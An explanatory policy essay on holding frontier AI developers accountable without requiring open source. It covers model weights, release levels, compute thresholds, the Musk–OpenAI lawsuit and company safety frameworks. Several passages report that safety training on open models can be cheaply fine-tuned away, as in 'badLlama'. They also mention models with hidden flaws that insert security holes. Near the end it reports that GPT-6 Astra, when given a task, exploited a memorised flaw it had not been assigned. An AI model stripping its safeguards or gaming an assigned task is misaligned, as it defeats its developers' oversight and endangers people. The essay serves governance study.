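# Regulating frontier AI models without requiring them to be open source

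## Frontier models, openness and accountability: the basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build most frontier models, and they keep the strongest ones private, so customers can use them but cannot obtain a copy. Governments have begun to regulate frontier models because the same abilities can be used for good or harm. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give automated hacking as an example and add that people rely more heavily on a model as it improves, so its failures can do more harm.

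Much of the argument over regulation concerns secrecy. Some critics argue that nobody can hold a company accountable for a model it refuses to publish. Others think published safety plans, audits, government access, incident reports and penalties are enough. People on both sides often use "open", "transparent" and "accountable" almost interchangeably, though the words mean different things.

### Weights, and who holds them

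A frontier model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training uses large amounts of data to adjust these numbers step by step until the model produces useful output. The resulting numbers are called weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Anyone who has the weights, the software to run them and enough hardware has a working copy of the model.

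With a closed model, only the developer (and perhaps its cloud provider) holds the weights. Users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Every request therefore passes through machines that the developer controls, so the developer can look for signs of misuse and suspend accounts. It can also quickly tighten the model's safeguards for every user at once, or switch the model off if it turns out to be dangerous.

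Publishing a model's weights ends most of the developer's control over it. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) warn that careless access makes safeguards easier to bypass, because users can retrain the model to remove them or use what they learn from the model to design better attacks on them. Copies can also spread with no way to retract them, and the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to install it.

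Keeping a model closed gives a company real but incomplete control over it. Users find prompts that get around its safeguards, and thieves may steal its weights. Kembery and Reed cite research on how much of a commercial model's weights an attacker can recover just by querying it. They also say that too little access slows safety research, leaves useful applications unbuilt, and leaves decisions about advanced AI to fewer people. Holding the weights lets a company monitor and withdraw a model, but doesn't require it to do either.

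### Degrees of release

Between secrecy and full publication lie several arrangements. The researcher Irene Solaiman set out six in 2023, which Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, take up:

- fully closed: the model stays inside the company, whose own staff may use it heavily;
- gradual or staged release: a few outsiders get it first;
- hosted access: people use it on the developer's own site or app;
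- cloud or API access: other companies can also build it into their products;
- downloadable: anyone can take a copy of the weights;
- fully open: the materials behind the weights are public too.

Anthropic's rollout of Claude Mythos in 2026 is an example of staged release. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* recounts that the company limited the model to vetted partners, arguing that wider access would help cybercriminals before defenders could adapt. A company can also mix levels of access. Kembery and Reed imagine one that gives the weights to a government safety institute, lets trusted researchers retrain the model through an API, and offers the public a chat window. This matters for regulation because an inspector can have far deeper access than the public.

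Nobel and colleagues think even a six-step scale is too simple. A model has several components, including its data, code, weights and documentation, and a developer can open or close each one separately. The most common confusion about which components are open is between open-weight and open-source models.

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a definition for AI as well. Under the Open Source Initiative's version 1.0, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it, all without asking permission. These freedoms mean little to a person who lacks the materials, so the definition also requires what a skilled person would need to change the system properly:

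- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- information about the training data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third requirement is for information about the training data, and some of the data itself may stay private. A developer must describe all of it, including any data it cannot share, and say where others can get whatever is public or for sale. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, explains that training data is not equivalent to source code because practitioners do not necessarily need it to modify a trained model.

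Many models called open source fail this test. OSPO Alliance (2025), a set of introductory slides, lists Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among those that do not comply, and gives OLMo and Pythia, two models from research groups, as examples that do. DeepSeek-V4 looks like another open-weight model. Anyone can download its weights, but its technical report describes the training data only by kind (web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and so on), which falls well short of a complete description. So a demand that a company "open-source" its model may be a demand for the weights alone, which let outsiders run and alter the model, or for a record of how the company made it, which would give a regulator something quite different.

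### Accountability and transparency

The word "accountability" is just as loose. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complains that it has come to resemble a dustbin for good intentions, and proposes a narrow definition that an observer can check. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A later account, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, breaks the relationship into much the same steps.

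Scholars dispute whether the last element belongs in the definition. Bovens insists on it because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He reads "consequences" broadly, to include fines, criminal penalties, bad publicity and forced resignation. They can come from a body other than the forum that passed judgement. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act. The obligation to give an account can also be informal or self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit.

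Transparency therefore falls short of accountability. Bovens calls open government and freedom of information important prerequisites for accountability, since a forum needs information. But public information may not reach anyone who has the job of examining it and the power to demand an answer.

Drug regulation shows that transparency and accountability can exist without each other. A company that makes a drug for the American market gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, a detailed description of its manufacturing process, and the FDA keeps the trade secrets in it confidential. FDA inspectors visit the factory, read production records and question staff. They write down the faults they find, and the company explains how it will correct them. If the agency is not satisfied, it can issue a warning letter, refuse to approve a product, or ask a court to stop production.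 Patients and rival firms never see the process, but they can read many of the warning letters, which the FDA publishes. This arrangement meets every part of Bovens's definition of accountability, although the process stays secret. Conversely, a manufacturer that posted its whole process online in a country without drug inspectors would be transparent but not accountable to anyone.

The developer of a frontier model is the actor. Laws differ on who the forum is, what it may ask and what it can do about a bad answer. A safety framework, which is a company's own written plan for severe risks, provides some of the explanation the developer owes but does not create a forum.

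### Compute thresholds

A law on frontier models also has to define which models it covers. Most do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, measured in single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Two thresholds are common. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The other threshold, 10²⁶ operations, first appeared in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

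A common rule of thumb gives a model's total:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter afterwards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token, so the smaller number goes into the formula. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

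6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

The result is 3% below the European threshold and less than a tenth of 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips.

The calculation covers only pre-training, the large initial run. A recital of the AI Act also includes later work that enhances a model before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much computation as pre-training, though a few cases take much more. An addition of a little over 3% would put DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the threshold, and because the formula is approximate, it cannot show whether the model is above or below it. Heim and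 Koessler would exclude the later work because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and recounting each time would be a heavy burden.

Legislators like the measure for practical reasons. A company can estimate the total before training begins, so duties can apply while the model is still in development. The total also tracks cost. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumptions about rental prices, the computation costs about $7 million for a 10²⁵ model and $70 million for a 10²⁶ model, which keeps most universities and start-ups out of scope. A company also cannot cut the total for a given method without making the model worse. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the European Commission's guidelines stress that providers can estimate this single number fairly easily. The Commission nonetheless regards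 it as an imperfect proxy that it may replace, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide, *EU AI Act obligations on general-purpose AI model providers*.

Computation is an imperfect proxy for risk because it is only loosely and indirectly linked to it. More computation tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean greater risk, but each link is loose. Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler accept that the proxy is crude, but defend using a threshold only to identify which models deserve a closer look. The safeguards a model needs should then be based on tests of what it can do.

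That defence works only if the filter catches the right models, and it has begun to miss some. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the best closed models by only three to six months, yet its pre-training compute falls below both thresholds. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company reports that a newer base model matches V4-Pro's base model while activating at most 16 billion parameters per token. With the same 33 trillion tokens, the formula would give the newer model about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the earlier figure. These results come from the company's own tests, but they fit the general trend towards more capability per operation.

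A single total of training computation also treats all operations alike. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI trained further to reason through problems. It concludes that a small amount of reasoning training brought large gains on science and mathematics tests, where the same computation used for more pre-training would have brought almost none. The total leaves out computation used after training, when a model works longer on a user's question. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing thresholds, found none that attaches a duty to this later computation.

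A fixed threshold covers more and more models as chips get cheaper and training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. It is not obvious whether an update should lower the threshold, because algorithms have improved, or raise it, because a growing number of unremarkable models exceed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes accepting an imperfect proxy, because it is easy to administer and predictable for companies, but writing the law so that officials can change it.

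Secrecy also makes the computation harder to count. The calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro depends on parameter and token figures that DeepSeek chose to publish. When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI has to estimate the computation from the model's test scores. A regulator can demand the figure from the company. Heim and Koessler suggest checking it with the data-centre operators who supply the computation, since they can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design.

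## The argument that accountability does not require open source

A regulator can demand facts that a company refuses to publish, but advocates of openness would rather not depend on the regulator. Anyone who has a model's weights can test a developer's claims without the developer's permission. If a company claims that its model refuses to write malicious software, a university laboratory can download the model, try to make it write some, and publish the method. Other laboratories can then repeat the experiment on the same model. With a closed model, the company decides who may run such tests, and it can alter the model before anyone repeats them.

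Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, trace this hope to open-source software, where a large community reads the code and often repairs faults quickly. They think part of the analogy holds for AI, because researchers anywhere can attack a downloadable model and look for bias or dangerous advice. The maker of a closed model uses fewer testers and often keeps their findings private, so outsiders have to trust the company. Some research also needs the weights themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, give the example of interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings and cannot always be done through an ordinary interface.

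Openness may also spread power, which is the main concern of Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and raised the possibility of licensing their developers. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A law that requires such a guarantee therefore pushes developers to offer the model only through a narrow service such as a chat window. People inside the company can still retrain the full model, study it and use it to build the next one. They gain an advantage over everyone who has only the service, including the governments that are supposed to supervise them.

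Howard expects ambitious people to respond by stealing the weights, spending the roughly $100 million he thought a model would cost, or working their way into the companies and agencies in charge. He would rather give defenders the full technology too, because he thinks most people will use it to create and protect. The law would regulate risky uses of AI, hold people who misuse it liable, and require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure.

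A more recent version of the case is AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary written just after OpenAI released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in about five years. OpenAI approved the release partly because GPT-OSS was weaker than its best closed models, and Meta was suggesting that it might keep future models private. The commentary warns that if every strong model stays closed, businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential technology from a handful of firms. It would allow open release by default and restrict it only on confident evidence of a serious risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Although it defends openness, it would accept requirements beyond releasing the weights, in the form of a law that makes frontier developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with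 government bodies and document their decision to release.

### OpenAI's founding promise

Critics of closed models often cite OpenAI's own history. When it began as a non-profit in December 2015, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. It now keeps its strongest models private. Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave $38 million in the early years, sued the company in 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*, he asked the court to order OpenAI to make all its research and technology public.

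It was never clear that OpenAI had promised this. Musk relied on a "Founding Agreement", but Fortune (2024) reported that he had failed to produce one and argued instead that the non-profit's certificate of incorporation reflected it. OpenAI (2024) answered with an old email exchange in which Musk replied "Yup" to Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder. Sutskever had written that it would make sense to become less open as the organisation got closer to building AI, and that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, even if OpenAI did not share the science.

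The main text of OpenAI's post quoted only part of Sutskever's sentence. VentureBeat printed the rest, in which he called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". The full email weakens Musk's claim that the founders had agreed to open-source everything. It is also unflattering to OpenAI, because outsiders had taken its openness for a principle while its research director was defending it, at least in part, as a way to hire people.

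By the time of the trial, the dispute had moved away from publication. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) still described OpenAI as a charity "committed to safety and transparency", but it mainly accused OpenAI's leaders of turning the charity into a business. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he sought more than $130 billion for OpenAI's non-profit arm, the removal of chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, and the reversal of the corporate restructuring, none of which would have made OpenAI publish a model.

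On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine in Oakland, California, deliberated for less than two hours and found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives the time limits as three years for the charity claim and two for the unjust enrichment claim. The jury's role was only advisory, but CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, so neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission.

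Musk said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal analysis from after 10 August, explains that he could not normally appeal immediately because antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending in the same case. A separate suit by Musk's companies also concerns competition. It is due for trial in Texas in March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

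The Oakland trial is still useful evidence on accountability. The parties put hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes before the court, along with Brockman's diaries, and the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft testified. No one could have learned any of this from a model's weights. But a court that can compel evidence may still never reach a judgement. This one didn't, because the plaintiff had waited too long to sue.

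### The opposing argument, premise by premise

People who think accountability can do without open source don't have to show that openness is bad. Their argument has four premises:

1. Accountability needs information, judgement and consequences.
2. Published weights supply only part of the information.
3. Other means, such as audits and compulsory reports, can supply the rest.
4. Nobody can undo publication, and it lets users remove a model's safeguards.

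If all four are true, a legislature can hold developers accountable without requiring them to publish their weights, and it has a reason not to require this.

**Information, judgement and consequences.** This premise restates Bovens's definition of accountability. An advocate of openness can accept the definition and answer that publication lets the public do the judging, because researchers find faults, newspapers report them and customers leave. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence. Official judges may also do worse than the public. Howard fears that a licensing board would fall under the influence of the companies it licensed, and would become enormously powerful because it decided who could build the technology.

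Publicity changes companies' behaviour only if they care about their reputation, and researchers with a copy of the weights cannot make anyone answer follow-up questions. Howard's own remedy, liability for harmful uses, depends on courts that can compel evidence and award damages. His worry about regulatory capture applies much more to licensing than to audits or incident reports, because a licensing board can shut newcomers out of the market and an official who receives incident reports cannot.

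Legal scholars and computer scientists argued that accountability doesn't require open source before large language models existed. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues, 2017) argued that disclosing the source code of ordinary software is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a computer made a decision properly. Few people can read the code, and reading it doesn't prove that an agency ran that version on a particular day. A model's weights are even harder to interpret than code, because nobody can work out how a model will behave by looking at a trillion numbers. *Seeing without Knowing* (Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, 2018) warned more generally against assuming that a person who can see inside a system understands it or has the power to change it.

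Nobel and colleagues give the small example of a model that overuses the word "delve". Outsiders can notice the habit and may guess that it came from formal Nigerian English in the model's training text, but they cannot check without the training data.

A developer that met the Open Source Initiative's definition would publish its code and a full description of its data as well as its weights, and outsiders could then trace many faults to their causes. This makes the case for requiring open source considerably stronger than the case for requiring open weights. But this record of how the company built the model would not include the results of confidential tests, the discussion that led to the release, or what managers did when an employee raised a concern.

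Full openness may also spread power less widely than its supporters hope. *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, 2024) points out that a few large companies control the computing power and other resources needed to build and run big models. A small firm may be free to rebuild a published model but unable to afford to do so.

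An auditor can examine a model's weights in confidence, just as an FDA inspector sees a secret manufacturing process. The auditor can also read test records and question staff, which someone who has only downloaded the model cannot do. Kroll and colleagues describe a way for a company to keep a file secret and still prove later that it hasn't been changed. The company runs the file through a mathematical function that produces a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the file from the code, but if the company later gives an auditor a different file, it won't produce the same code. A matching code shows that the auditor has the original file, but not that the model in it is safe.

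Howard also supplies the best objection here. A company knows far more about its model than any official does, and it can choose which records to volunteer, steer an inspector towards easy questions, or hire away the inspector's best staff. The public has to trust an inspection it cannot repeat. Penalties for false statements and deeper access for evaluators reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

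The third premise is the weakest of the four because it is about what audits and reports *can* do. In a country with only voluntary reports that nobody checks, published weights would be a clear improvement, and advocates of openness would be right to ask for them. Whether actual laws do better depends on their funding, their penalties and the access they give.

**Irreversibility.** A legislature can repeal an audit requirement, and a company can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can close a model once it is open. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Nobel and colleagues report that dismantling safety measures added after training costs under $200. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated some of the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Users can even weaken the safeguards by accident when they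 fine-tune a model on harmless data.

Fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of hardware and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse them in this way. This offers some protection, but if one such group removes the safeguards and uploads the altered model, far less skilled people can download it.

One objection is that this matters only if publication adds to the danger. Policy researchers call that added danger marginal risk, and it is very small when a model offers only what anyone can already get cheaply elsewhere. AI Frontiers claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage, and that other barriers, such as controls on companies that sell synthetic DNA, would still work. Closed models are vulnerable too. Some developers let customers fine-tune them through an API, which Tse and colleagues note can override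 their safeguards.

These are good reasons to let developers publish models that are well behind the frontier. They are much weaker reasons to publish frontier models, because nobody yet knows what a new model adds. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos suggests that at least one company thinks the claim about negligible advantages no longer holds. Anthropic profits from keeping its models closed, so its judgement needs independent checking. But the uncertainty is a reason to wait, because a developer that keeps a model closed for six months can still publish it afterwards.

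The four premises therefore support only a limited conclusion, that no rule should require developers to publish their models in order to be accountable. They give a government no reason to ban open models in general, and developers remain free to publish if the risks are low.

### Five questions about one model

The table uses the example of a hypothetical company that sells access to a frontier model through an app. It compares what outsiders could learn if the company published the model's weights with what an inspector could learn from the company's internal records.

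| Question | Published weights | Company records |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help someone make a pathogen? | Partly: outsiders can remove the safeguards and test what it knows | Partly: they include the developer's own tests |
| What did the developer's own tests show? | No | Yes |
| Does the company use a stronger model internally? | No | Yes |
| Is the company catching misuse? | No | Partly: they cover only the misuse it noticed |
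| Has the company silently changed the model it serves? | Partly: users can compare the service with their own copy | Yes, if an inspector can check them against the servers |

Weights are most useful on the pathogen question. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary testing, in which someone types questions and reads the answers, shows only the minimum a model can do. A tester who can alter the weights gets much closer to measuring the worst case. It would still take trials with people to learn whether the model's advice would get someone through the practical laboratory work, because neither the weights nor the records would settle that. A government institute with a private copy could run the same tests as the public, without having to publish a recipe to support its findings.

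The questions about internal tests and internal models concern the company's conduct. Outsiders with the weights could run their own tests and might well get a more reliable answer than the company did, but they would need the company's records to learn whether it had seen a dangerous result and released the model anyway. They also couldn't tell from the weights of the model on sale whether the company's staff may be using a stronger one.

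Publishing a model's weights makes its misuse harder to investigate. When a company hosts the model itself, it can search its logs for suspicious requests and count the accounts it has suspended, and an inspector can check whether it investigated the warnings it received. Once people run the model on their own machines, there is no central log of how they use it, and examining the weights won't show this either.

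Openness has an advantage in detecting silent changes to a model. A customer who runs a downloaded copy knows that nobody has changed it. Customers of the hosted service can send the same questions to it and to a downloaded copy, then compare the answers. However, a difference might come from a new filter or a change in the hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation, with the weights unchanged. An inspector could use the published code that Kroll and colleagues describe to confirm that the file on the company's servers was the approved one, but would still need to look at the servers to know that they were running it.

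The choice of questions favours records, because most of them are about what the company did. Weights would be more useful for other questions, such as whether a model has the hidden flaws AI Frontiers mentions, which make it insert security holes in software or repeat foreign propaganda. Many independent researchers with full access would probably have a better chance of finding these flaws than one inspector. A government that relies on closed access has to provide that variety of expertise some other way.

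### What open releases have shown so far

Outsiders have learned a good deal about models from open releases, though often with help from documents that the developers chose to publish alongside them. Researchers have learned most about safeguards. Tse and colleagues recount that researchers have used open models to compare ways of making safeguards last, with the best results so far coming from removing hazardous material from the data before training begins. A model that never learned something resists later attempts to bring it out far better than one trained to refuse. The method has limits, since a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. Closed developers can use this finding too, which is an argument for having some capable open models even if the most capable ones stay closed.

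Tse and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, to illustrate how better reasoning makes a model more useful to someone who means harm if its safeguards are easy to bypass. Further fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards still more, and DeepSeek could not recall the weights once it had published them.

Before OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate the worst case by fine-tuning the model for biological and cyber misuse and comparing the results with other open and closed models. This was a serious test, and others can repeat it because the weights are public. Still, OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result was acceptable. If outsiders had later found a worse outcome, they could have embarrassed the company but not withdrawn the model.

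Some developers try to keep some control over their models by attaching licence conditions to the download. Nobel and colleagues examine the licence for Llama 3.2, one of Meta's open-weight models. It requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and it forbids a list of harmful uses. Meta can easily notice a breach of the first condition, because it affects a few large companies that have lawyers and public products. The ban on harmful uses is harder to enforce because it also applies to anonymous people running the model on their own computers. Somebody still made "badLlama", a version without the safeguards, which Nobel and colleagues think plausibly broke the licence.

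The conditions also tend to disappear as people copy and modify a model. By August 2025, AI Frontiers counted more than 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Tse and colleagues report that the sites hosting such versions do not reliably preserve the original conditions when users re-upload a model. Someone who downloads a copy of a copy may never see the conditions. Even if a developer learns of a breach, it has to find the person responsible without logs.

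Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework for developers who release open-weight models. It comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. Most of a developer's usual controls stop working on the day of release, so the important decisions have to be made before then.

They advise a developer to judge a model by what a capable attacker could turn it into, and to set the danger line lower than for a closed model with the same abilities. The judgement also takes in where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and how well society could cope. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

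- green: the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer publishes the weights with documentation;
- yellow: the risk is tolerable with precautions, so the developer gives access in stages, or only to vetted users;
- red: the model crosses a line such as serious help with biological weapons, so the developer suspends the release.

The amount of checking rises with a model's capability relative to the best closed models. A model that surpassed them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well behind would get a lighter review.

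Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then a wider group received access, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account relies on a statement from Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, so it is weak evidence that the tests were any good. It does show that a company committed to open weights can accept a period of closed testing.

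The framework is more useful as advice than as a means of accountability. It relies on an overall judgement and sets no numerical limit, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and nobody has the job of overruling them. The authors acknowledge that many small increases in risk can add up when each new model is compared with existing ones. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next developer, so every increase can look minor. They also leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a published model and does harm with it. If a developer discovers that a published model belongs in the red zone, the framework's only remedies depend on other people, such as the hosting sites and the defenders of likely targets.

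### When open models follow months behind

Someone who accepts this argument may still doubt that it will matter for long. If a government supervises only closed models and open models soon match them, the same abilities will be available without supervision a little later.

The gap between closed and open-weight models appears to be short. DeepSeek's own estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was three to six months, though the gap in a particular skill such as hacking may be larger or smaller than the gap in general reasoning scores. If the estimate is roughly right, an ability that appears in a closed model in January could be available to anyone with enough hardware by July, so monitoring and account suspensions would have delayed its spread by six months at most.

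The rules may also make the problem worse by encouraging open developers to stay just below the threshold at which duties begin. AI Frontiers argues that duties designed around closed models are easier for closed developers to meet, since they can see and control how customers use their products. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is within 3% of the European threshold, though there is no evidence that DeepSeek aimed for that.

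The objection largely succeeds as a point about keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation. Restricting access delays their spread, but the delay is valuable only if people use it, for example to repair vulnerable software before attackers have the same tools, or to get DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Tse and colleagues make the same point when they ask whether society's defences are improving faster than open models.

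The objection is weaker against accountability in general. A law can cover open developers too. The European Union exempts open-source models from some duties but withdraws the exemption from those that pose systemic risk. Enforcement is difficult if the developer is in another country and has already published the weights, although the large hosting sites are easier to reach. And an open model released months later won't reveal much of what a regulator wants to know about a closed developer, such as whether it ignored a warning.

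A short lag between closed and downloadable models gives governments another reason to examine the closed ones. Dangerous abilities will usually appear first in the strongest models, most of which are closed. If companies must report what their tests find, officials learn several months in advance what downloadable models may soon be able to do.

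## Safety frameworks written by the companies

A company can warn officials about a dangerous ability only if it tests for that ability and has some idea of what result would be alarming. Most leading developers now set this out in a safety framework. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. They differ in detail, but the basic procedure is the same:

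1. The company names a risk, such as help with making biological weapons.
2. It sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make that risk serious.
3. It tests new models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
4. If a model has reached it, the company applies the safeguards tied to that threshold.
5. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or to continue developing it.
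6. The company publishes an account of the tests and the decision.

The order of the steps matters because a company that chose its threshold after seeing the test results, with a launch date approaching, would be tempted to set it just above the model's score.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to harm on this scale: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that could let models improve themselves. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known pathogen, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical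 threshold creates a danger with no real precedent, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was the first model to reach the Critical threshold.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

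OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 322 questions about virology experiments. OpenAI set the warning score at 31%, which about a fifth of human experts would beat, and Astra scored 56%. Experts can follow up with slower investigations. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, which recommends what to do. The company's top executives decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

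OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It looked for better evidence over the following weeks. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another that it had memorized.

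OpenAI's experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without giving it advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to find a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

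Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 34. But Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI declared the model Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), although it could have cited this failure to argue that Astra was still below the threshold.

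The safeguards had to deal with people who might misuse Astra and with the possibility that Astra would start an attack on its own. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that these precautions might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

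It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise about development. In the April 2025 framework, it promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development, as the framework required. OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, and by the time it did, it had described its new controls. But the framework doesn't explain what counts as having "specified" safeguards and controls, so outsiders can't tell whether the company complied.

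On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting it. OpenAI released Astra 16 days later, with the April 2025 version of the framework still in force.

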